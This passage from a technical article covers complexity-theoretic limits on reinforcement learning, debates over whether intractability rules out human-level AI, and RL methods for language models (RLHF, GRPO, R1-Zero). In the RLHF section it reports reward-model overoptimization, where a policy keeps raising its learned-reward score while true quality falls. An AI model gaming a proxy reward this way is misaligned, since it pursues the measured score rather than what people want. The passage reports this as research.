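Kane and colleagues instead have the simulator give a reward of 0 after every failed run, and choose $r$ so large that the learner can't tell the difference. With 10 variables and $r = 8$, the real game would give a nonzero reward after a failed run with probability below $10^{-56}$, so a learner that takes $10^{16}$ steps will almost certainly never receive one. A larger $r$ also adds features, which gives a polynomial-time learner more time, but the chance of a nonzero reward shrinks much faster than that time grows.

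This proof needs the rewards to be random. If a failed run gave the exact number $g$ as its reward, the learner could work out $D$ from it. Each known $D$ gives a linear equation in the solution's entries, and $v$ independent equations determine them all. When rewards and moves are both deterministic, an algorithm by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy solves linear problems in time proportional to $dH$. In ordinary regression, a learner can average out noise with more examples, but here the signal appears only once in $10^{56}$ runs, so no practical number of runs is enough to detect it.

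### Quasi-polynomial and exponential bounds

A proof that rules out polynomial time still allows algorithms that are only slightly slower. Quasi-polynomial time, such as $d^{\log d}$, lies between polynomial and exponential. At $d = 1{,}000$, with logarithms to base 2, $d^{\log d}$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, while $2^d$ is about $10^{301}$.

To prove a stronger bound, Kane and colleagues needed a stronger assumption, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis (rETH), which extends ETH to algorithms that use random numbers and sometimes make mistakes. In their 2022 paper, they used rETH to rule out algorithms that run in time $d^{O(\log d/\log\log d)}$. The game can't give a much higher bound, because a learner with that much time may play often enough to receive rewards after failed runs and learn from them.

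The 2023 paper redesigned the game so that failed runs earn a reward with only exponentially small probability. A reward of $e^{-(l+D)}$ would have done this, but it isn't linear in any short list of features, so the new game has rounds and its reward is the product of one simple polynomial per round. Each polynomial approximates $e^{-cx}$, where $x$ is the number of changes in that round and $c$ is larger in later rounds. Delaying a correction therefore always lowers the reward more than making it now, and the best policy makes every correction in the current round. The agent also has to change variables from broken clauses in every round, so it can't keep its reward high by changing nothing.

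Kane and colleagues proved that, under rETH, no algorithm solves these games in time exponential in roughly the fourth root of $d$ or $H$, whichever is smaller. The best known algorithm takes time exponential in roughly the smaller of $d$ and $\sqrt{H}$. A second theorem almost closes the gap for $H$, but requires at least $H^{\log H}$ features. These lower bounds describe growth, and they imply little running time at moderate sizes. If the smaller of $d$ and $H$ is 10,000, its fourth root is 10, and $e^{10}$ is only about 22,000.

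In both games, the formula has to fit only the optimal values. If the values of every policy are linear, a learner with a simulator can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) covers the case in between, where the values are linear for every policy in a given set and the learner has to come close to the best policy in that set.

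Karimi and Tan considered two common kinds of policy set. A greedy policy scores each action by a weighted sum of its features and takes the action with the highest score. For the set of all greedy policies, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. A softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, as many policy-gradient agents do. For softmax policies, Karimi and Tan prove a lower bound on running time that is exponential in roughly the cube root of $d$, assuming rETH. Both sets are infinite, so even a formula that fits infinitely many policies may not be enough to make learning tractable.

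### Exploring and predicting

One objection to such proofs is that supervised learning is also intractable in the worst case. Theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a neural network can represent, yet networks learn to recognise speech and predict the shapes of proteins. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked, in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, whether RL becomes easy if prediction is easy.

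A block MDP has a few hidden states but very many possible observations. For example, a robot with a camera may be in one of ten rooms and never see the same image twice. Each image is enough to identify the room, whereas an observation in a general POMDP may not identify the state. The agent still has to learn which images belong to which room. Exploring means finding, without any reward, a set of policies that together reach every accessible room.

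Their proof relies on a problem called learning parities with noise (LPN), in which the goal is to recover a secret string of $n$ bits from samples. Each sample consists of a random set of positions and the parity of the secret's bits there (whether their sum is odd or even), but the parity is wrong with probability $1/2 - \delta$. Without these errors, $n$ independent samples would give $n$ linear equations that could be solved quickly for the secret. The best known algorithms for the noisy problem are only a little faster than trying every string.

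In a simple two-step world, the hidden state $b$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees an observation and picks an action, also 0 or 1. If the action equals $b$, the next state is 0, and otherwise it is 1. To reach state 0 every time, the agent has to recover $b$ from the observation. But the observation consists of an LPN sample with $b$ added to its parity and an encrypted copy of $b$, so recovering $b$ requires the secret.

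Suppose $\delta = 0.1$, so that 40% of parities are wrong. A predictor gets labels, and say that a label agrees with $b$ 90% of the time. Subtracting the label from the parity removes $b$ and leaves a sample that is wrong 42% of the time. An explorer has no labels. All it can do is compare the two observations from one run, in which $b$ appears twice and cancels out. The two errors then combine, and the result is wrong 48% of the time:

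$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

The predictor's samples are 8 percentage points better than chance and the explorer's only 2, so the explorer needs about 16 times as many. With $\delta = 0.001$, it needs 160,000 times as many. The computing time also grows, and Golowich and colleagues assume that near a noise rate of one half it grows faster than any power of $1/\delta$. The full proof uses longer runs because random actions are enough to explore a world with two steps. It shows that for any fixed power of the problem's size, exploring some worlds takes longer than predicting by at least that factor.

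A second theorem covers agents that do receive rewards. Even if such an agent could query an accurate predictor instantly, it would still need exponential time in some worlds, unless the predictor's error were exponentially small. In these worlds, every list of actions fixed in advance leads to the same mix of hidden states. The agent can't produce labels that tell the states apart, so it has no useful query to make. The proof assumes that pseudorandom permutations exist. These are ways of scrambling data with a secret key so that no fast program can distinguish the scrambling from random.

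The LPN assumption has not been refuted, but the proof needs a strong version of it. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes LPN as decoding corrupted messages in a random code. Cryptographers have used it since the 1990s, and in September 2026 *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* still listed it as a common hardness assumption. Golowich and colleagues assume that no algorithm solves LPN in time $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$ at a noise rate of $1/2 - 2^{-n/\log\log n}$. The best known algorithm, from 2003, takes $2^{O(n/\log\log\log n)}$. The two exponents are close, so a moderate improvement on that algorithm would refute the assumption.

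In a joint statement with Anthropic on 5 December 2026, OpenAI reported that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which include schemes based on learning with errors, a close relative of LPN. This is mildly reassuring about LPN in general, but it isn't evidence about noise rates so close to one half.

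### When learning is efficient

Each of these proofs depends on the problem lacking some structure, and adding structure can make the problem tractable. Efficient algorithms exist for linear problems if the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Kane and colleagues suggest that problems may also be easier if the best action in every state is clearly better than the second best.

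For block MDPs, Golowich and colleagues describe three cases in which a good predictor is enough:

- The agent already has data that covers every part of the world, so it doesn't need to explore.
- Each run lasts only one step, so random actions explore everything.
- The hidden state changes without randomness. The agent can then explore with fixed lists of actions, and use the predictor to discard lists that lead to places it has already reached.

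Hidden states are less of an obstacle when observations are informative. In 2022 Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi studied POMDPs in which any two clearly different beliefs about the hidden state lead to clearly different observations. The agent then corrects a mistaken belief quickly, and can act almost optimally while remembering only its recent steps. The number of steps it must remember grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so planning takes quasi-polynomial time. With two actions and two observations, there are about a million possible histories of 10 steps and about $10^{60}$ of 100 steps. The POMDPs in the classical PSPACE proof lack such informative observations, because they hide a clause from the agent for the whole run.

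### After the refutation of ETH

In October 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted ETH with algorithms that also count a formula's solutions. OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length. Cook attributes the simpler, 18-page proof that followed to Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

Both companies' algorithms are deterministic. A randomised algorithm is free to ignore its random numbers, so rETH is false as well. The bounds that relied on either hypothesis have lost their premise, while the rest of the results are unaffected:

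| Result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time learner for linear values (Kane and colleagues, 2022) | NP ≠ RP | Unaffected |
| Quasi-polynomial bound for the same problem (2022) | rETH | Premise false |
| Exponential bounds for the same problem (Kane and colleagues, 2023) | rETH | Premise false |
| Greedy policy sets (Karimi and Tan) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Exponential bound for softmax policy sets (Karimi and Tan) | rETH | Premise false |
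| Exploring takes longer than predicting (Golowich and colleagues) | LPN with high noise | Unaffected |
| An accurate predictor isn't enough in general (Golowich and colleagues) | Pseudorandom permutations | Unaffected |
| Planning with two or more steps of look-ahead (Pla and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Short tasks with hidden states; Bayes-optimal learning | P ≠ PSPACE | Unaffected |
| Long tasks described by rules; teams of agents | None | Unaffected |
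| Tasks with hidden states and no time limit; AIXI | None | Unaffected |

A problem isn't necessarily easy when the premise of its hardness proof is false. The reductions turn 3-SAT formulas into MDPs, so a fast learner would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but the converse doesn't follow. The best known algorithms for linear RL are no faster than they were before October. OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm also has no practical use, since Szeider calculated that it is just exhaustive search on every input that a computer could store.

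The refutation does weaken the case for other unproved assumptions, since one reason to believe them is that many people have looked for fast algorithms without success. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes that Anthropic overturned two more popular hardness conjectures at about the same time, both by tiny margins. But he had also given a better reason to believe that P ≠ NP, with no counterpart for ETH: a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would put every problem in NP in P.

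The 2023 reduction also still gives some evidence that linear RL is hard. Kane and colleagues had concluded from it that linear RL has no quasi-polynomial algorithm of the kind that exists for POMDPs with informative observations. That conclusion no longer follows without rETH, but such an algorithm would still solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in randomised quasi-polynomial time. Lance Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that OpenAI's algorithm is nowhere near fast enough to make all of NP subexponential.

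Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, that for some $c$ between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. If this hypothesis also holds for randomised algorithms, the 2023 construction still gives a lower bound for linear RL that is exponential, but in a smaller power of $d$ and $H$.

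## Whether an intractable optimum rules out human-level intelligence

It is tempting to conclude from the hardness theorems that RL agents can't reach human level. The argument has three steps:

1. No feasible program computes the optimal policy for every world.
2. Practical agents therefore fall short of the optimum in some worlds.
3. Practical agents will therefore stay below human level.

The last step also needs the premise that people are close to the optimum. Suppose the best possible score on some task is 100 and no feasible program can score more than 90. This limit keeps programs below human level only if people score more than 90, and the theorems don't cover human performance.

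AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any person, though not perfectly, so human-level play in Go does not require finding the optimum. The best human players were far enough below perfect play that a program could surpass them without reaching it.

### People as approximators

A brain is a physical system with limited time and memory. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second are enough to match the human brain's abilities. At that rate, a brain would perform $10^{24}$ operations in the $10^9$ seconds that Hinton allowed for a life. That is slightly fewer than the number of possible plans with 80 yes-or-no choices, so a brain couldn't check them all even if it did nothing else. A hundred times more operations would raise the limit by only six or seven choices.

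People cope with intractable problems because they rarely need exact answers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that human thought has to solve the "frame problem" of working out, after every action or new fact, which other beliefs need to change. Someone who moves a chair knows at once that the price of bread is still the same, but a program that checks every belief after every action soon has too much to check. The general problem is intractable, but Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Fodor didn't argue that people always solve it exactly. People often overlook consequences of their actions.

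One way to defend the premise is to deny that computers and brains have the same limits. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that human thought depends on processes that no Turing machine can reproduce. If he is right, there may be some human abilities that no program can match, but the reason would be the physics of the brain, not the difficulty of planning. No experiment has shown a person reliably solving an uncomputable problem.

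If people also only approximate the optimum, its intractability is no reason to expect programs either to remain below human level or to reach it.

### The best program for a given machine

An optimum that nobody can reach is a poor standard for judging agents. The economist Herbert Simon made this point about people and businesses in the 1950s. He proposed that they "satisfice", meaning they consider options only until one meets a preset aspiration level.

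Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each flat is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing subtracts 2 points for effort. If they take the first flat that scores above 80, they need five viewings on average and end up with a flat that scores 90 on average, for a net score of 80. If they raise this aspiration level to 95, the flat scores 97.5 on average but takes about 20 viewings to find, so the net score falls to 57.5. If they lower it to 50, the net score is 71.

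Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, consider satisficing useful for describing how people decide, but not a general guide to designing agents. An engineer can calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but the rest of the design stays fixed. They also reject three more demanding standards:

- **Perfect rationality:** the agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, as if thinking took no time.
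- **Calculative rationality:** the agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- **Metalevel rationality:** for each decision, the agent chooses the best calculation to carry out. But this choice takes time as well, and is often harder than the original decision.

Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. The bounded-optimal program for a machine $M$ is

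$$\ell_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\ell, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. $V$ is the program's expected performance when run on $M$ in real time, so an answer that comes too late does not improve performance. Perfect rationality takes the maximum over every way of responding to observations, including those that no program on $M$ could produce in time.

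A letter-sorting machine, for example, has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine has three rules for reading addresses. In figures that Russell and Subramanian use, the rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The slowest rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.21. The middle rule has a 50% chance, so its expected value is 0.25, and no sequence of rules does better. On a machine twice as fast, the expected values are 0.455 for the slowest rule and 0.375 for the middle one. The best program therefore depends on the machine, and it doesn't always include the most accurate rule.

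This definition gives a target that some program can always reach. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but nobody knows which one. The agent no longer has to compute the optimum, but the designer now has the difficult task of finding the program. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal agents only for a simple class of machines and tasks.

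By this standard, the questions are whether a real machine can run some program that performs as well as people do, and whether anyone can find that program. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has taken up both. Her "tractable cognition thesis" of 2008 holds that human mental abilities must be possible with realistic resources, so a psychological theory needs revision if it implies that people compute something intractable.

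Many theories fail this test. Models of perception, language, reasoning and decision-making are often NP-hard when they cover every kind of situation. Exact Bayesian updating of beliefs about many connected facts is one example. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximating the Bayesian answer is also intractable unless the problems have some special structure, so it isn't enough to assume that the mind approximates. People must therefore be dealing with a restricted class of problems, and a good theory has to describe that class.

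### A proof about finding the program

If the thesis is right and thought is a form of computation, an efficient program for human behaviour exists. But *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that finding such a program from data is intractable. This argument is stronger than the one based on the intractability of the optimum, because it doesn't assume that people are close to optimal.

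They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, present or future. She draws as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each sample pairs a situation $s$, described in up to $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

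$B_s$ is the set of things a person might do in situation $s$, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$, and Dr. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program can be equally small. For yes-or-no questions of 100 bits, each with one human-like answer, $d = 2$ would mean that the program only has to get 50.01% right, and that Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program once in 10,000 attempts. The "Ingenia Theorem" states that no polynomial-time method can meet even this standard.

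The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. Either a short, fast program predicts $y$ from $x$ every time, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 implies that this is intractable, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would solve it as follows:

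1. Give the method the samples, with each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find one that beats guessing after enough attempts. A few hundred million fresh samples are enough to distinguish 50.01% from 50%. If no program beats guessing, the method can't find one. A fast learning method would therefore solve an intractable problem. The proof doesn't use ETH, so the refutation of October 2026 doesn't affect it.

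Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling one ability at a time, because if building the parts and combining them were tractable, building the whole would be tractable too.

### Human behaviour or any behaviour

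The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied within two months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), pointing out that $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning during the argument. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it becomes whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided only that a program can sample from it quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on these other distributions. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which theorists had known in similar forms since the 1980s.

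Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also imply that classifying these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The same substitution works for deciding whether an image's average brightness exceeds a threshold, which a programmer can do in one line. A particular problem can be easy even if the class it belongs to is hard in general. For example, deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is NP-complete in general but easy if every clause has only two parts.

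The proof might be repaired if human behaviour included patterns as hard as those in the reduction. It could, because a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. But people have limited memory and write down intermediate steps, and Guerzhoy argues that data containing those steps may be much easier to learn from. He also considers someone who encrypts each message with a new secret random key. Neither an AI nor another person can predict the encrypted text without the key, so this failure wouldn't put the AI below human level.

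Children are another problem for the theorem's intended meaning. The theorem covers every learning method that a computer could run, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation. A child's brain is then one of these methods, and it learns human behaviour within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child also learns by acting and asking questions, while Dr. Ingenia only receives samples. But that would be an argument against learning from recorded data alone, and RL agents also learn by acting.

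Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Proving that it is or isn't would require a precise definition of human-like behaviour and some account of its structure. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. That year, van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated their conclusion in an article for psychologists, which Radboud University publicised, but they didn't answer his objection there.

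In his paper on language model scepticism, Guerzhoy adds an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human language. If producing such beings is intractable whenever P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an event. But his reply to van Rooij suggests a less dramatic explanation, that the particular problem evolution solved may have been much easier than the general one. This is possible because intractability describes how the required computation grows across a family of problems, and human intelligence arose once, in one world and at one size.

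### What the hardness results do support

Although the theorem doesn't apply specifically to human behaviour, it does support the weaker conclusion that no learning method is efficient in every world. An older theorem also leaves room for practical success. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with only three units can fit a given set of examples, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that Blum and Rivest's theorem means the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect training to find them.

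A similar limit applies to what any learner can infer, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an unknown rule labels each string of three bits with 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of five of the eight strings. The other three labels could be any of eight combinations. Averaged over those eight combinations, every way of guessing gets 1.5 of the three labels right. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems.

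A learner that starts with a suitable assumption does much better. If it assumes that the label copies one of the three bits, two examples can be enough. A label of 1 for 011 rules out the first bit, and a label of 0 for 001 then rules out the third. Only the second bit remains, so the learner knows all eight labels. Machine learning researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias, and it helps only if it fits the problem.

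Learners can also save effort by leaving part of the world unexplained. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow describes machine learning models as using probability to handle sources more complex than they are. An encryption program, for example, can produce a string of bits quickly, but nobody without the key can feasibly predict the next bit. A model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability does about as well as any feasible predictor, and can use its resources for patterns it can learn.

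### Where a good start can come from

An agent therefore needs a structured world and a starting point suited to that structure. Much of people's starting point comes from evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without a human-level designer. Evolution shows that a physical search can produce such intelligence, but not that the search takes little computation.

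In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the nervous systems of all the animals in human ancestry had performed. She estimated that the animals alive at a typical moment performed about $10^{25}$ operations a second in total. Over roughly a billion years, or on the order of $10^{16}$ seconds, that comes to about $10^{41}$ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times as large. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, training runs would reach Cotra's total in about 24 years.

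The estimate could be wrong by many powers of ten. Most of the animals were tiny, and both their number and the computation in each nervous system are uncertain. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year, and their range covered 13 powers of ten, largely because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Cotra's figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. However, an engineer may need far fewer trials than evolution did.

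Engineers can also avoid most of this search by using human data. Books and recorded games contain the results of work by people whose brains were shaped by evolution and who learned from earlier generations. Using these data can save a lot of search, as it did for AlphaStar, but they are less useful where people left out the steps behind their decisions.

Designers can build in some of an agent's starting assumptions, as they did with convolution in vision networks and the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero. Nobody knows which assumptions would suit general intelligence. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find them, but nobody has proved that they don't exist.

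The amount of training behind an agent's starting point matters only when human level is judged by learning. We don't count evolution or a person's earlier life as practice for a new game, so a fair comparison counts only the practice an agent needs after its general training.

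## Reinforcement learning added to language models (2022 to 2025)

A large language model begins reinforcement learning with a policy it has already learned from human text, so it can already write relevant sentences and sometimes gets the answer right. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the agent doesn't have to learn how its actions change the state, but it does have to learn which answers earn a reward.

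### Exploration with a head start

Suppose a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and only one answer, ten tokens long, earns a reward. Picking tokens at random would find that answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 would find it about once in a thousand. The Atari agents that never reached the first key in Montezuma's Revenge started without such prior knowledge. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) suggests that this knowledge may be crucial to efficient exploration.

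Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the head start with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ is the policy that training aims for. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is at least 1,000. $C$ is roughly the number of answers the starting model has to produce before a good one turns up by chance.

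Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs a running time of at least about $C$ in the worst case. The number of answers that someone has to score can be much smaller. For one known method, that number doesn't depend on $C$, but nobody knows how to run the method in polynomial time. This is another computational–statistical gap, like the one Kane and colleagues found for linear values. The proofs cover only a simple family of policies, but they suggest why pretraining matters so much. Although the hardness theorems still hold, pretraining makes $C$ small for questions similar to those people have written about.

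### A reward learned from human choices

Many tasks, such as summarising an article, have no score that a program can compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a score from people's choices. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps:

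1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices.
3. The policy-gradient algorithm PPO adjusted the language model to earn a high score from the reward model on 31,000 prompts.

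The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

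The third step doesn't maximise this score alone. It maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. In practice, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, programmers estimate it from the tokens the model actually generates.

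The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 1% of the time and answer B 99%, and A's score is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 2.7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, it gives A 60% of the time. If the starting model never gives an answer, the best policy never gives it either, however high that answer scores.

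The penalty is meant to keep the policy from maximizing the reward model's score, because that score only roughly measures what people want. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data wasn't used in training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when the policy moves too far from its starting point. A fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges, and the policy trained on scores from a second reward model, which had learned from the gold model's choices. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, but then fell while the training score kept rising.

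Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain part of this with a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Quadrupling $K$ doubles this limit until $K$ reaches the logarithm. Beyond that point, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it slowly. Even with $p = 1$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 10%.

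RLHF still made a large practical difference. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Answers that a program can check

A program can often check the answer to a mathematics or programming problem by comparing it with a known solution or running the code on test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with such a check.

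Tulu 3 used PPO, which normally trains a separate value network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This network is usually about as large as the language model itself. Its predictions are also unreliable for long answers, because the model may later correct an early mistake. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value network. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

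$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. GRPO then changes the model's parameters to increase the group's average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising a right answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its earlier value does not increase the objective further in that round. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from a reference model, as in RLHF.

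Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step also becomes more likely if the answer is right.

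If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a correct answer. The model no longer explores at random, but it still learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If only one of the eight answers is right, for example, its advantage is 2.65. The version they analysed also divides each answer's update by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000, so training favours long wrong answers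 over short ones. Removing both divisions stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, without reducing accuracy.

### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The first, R1-Zero, skipped the imitation step, in which a model learns to copy chosen worked solutions. The researchers suspected that such solutions would limit exploration, partly because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on their work and check it.

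R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The prompt required written reasoning followed by an answer, but didn't specify how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the requested format. In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Guo and colleagues put the cost of this training at about $202,000, not counting pretraining.

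R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, another set of competition questions, rose from about 55% to 90%.

The AIME result may be flawed because the pretraining data ran to July 2024, after the contest, and could have included the questions. The researchers removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with test questions or solutions, but they acknowledge that this would miss paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad is stronger evidence because the questions appeared after the pretraining data ended.

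R1-Zero's reasoning grew throughout training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward gave no credit for length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

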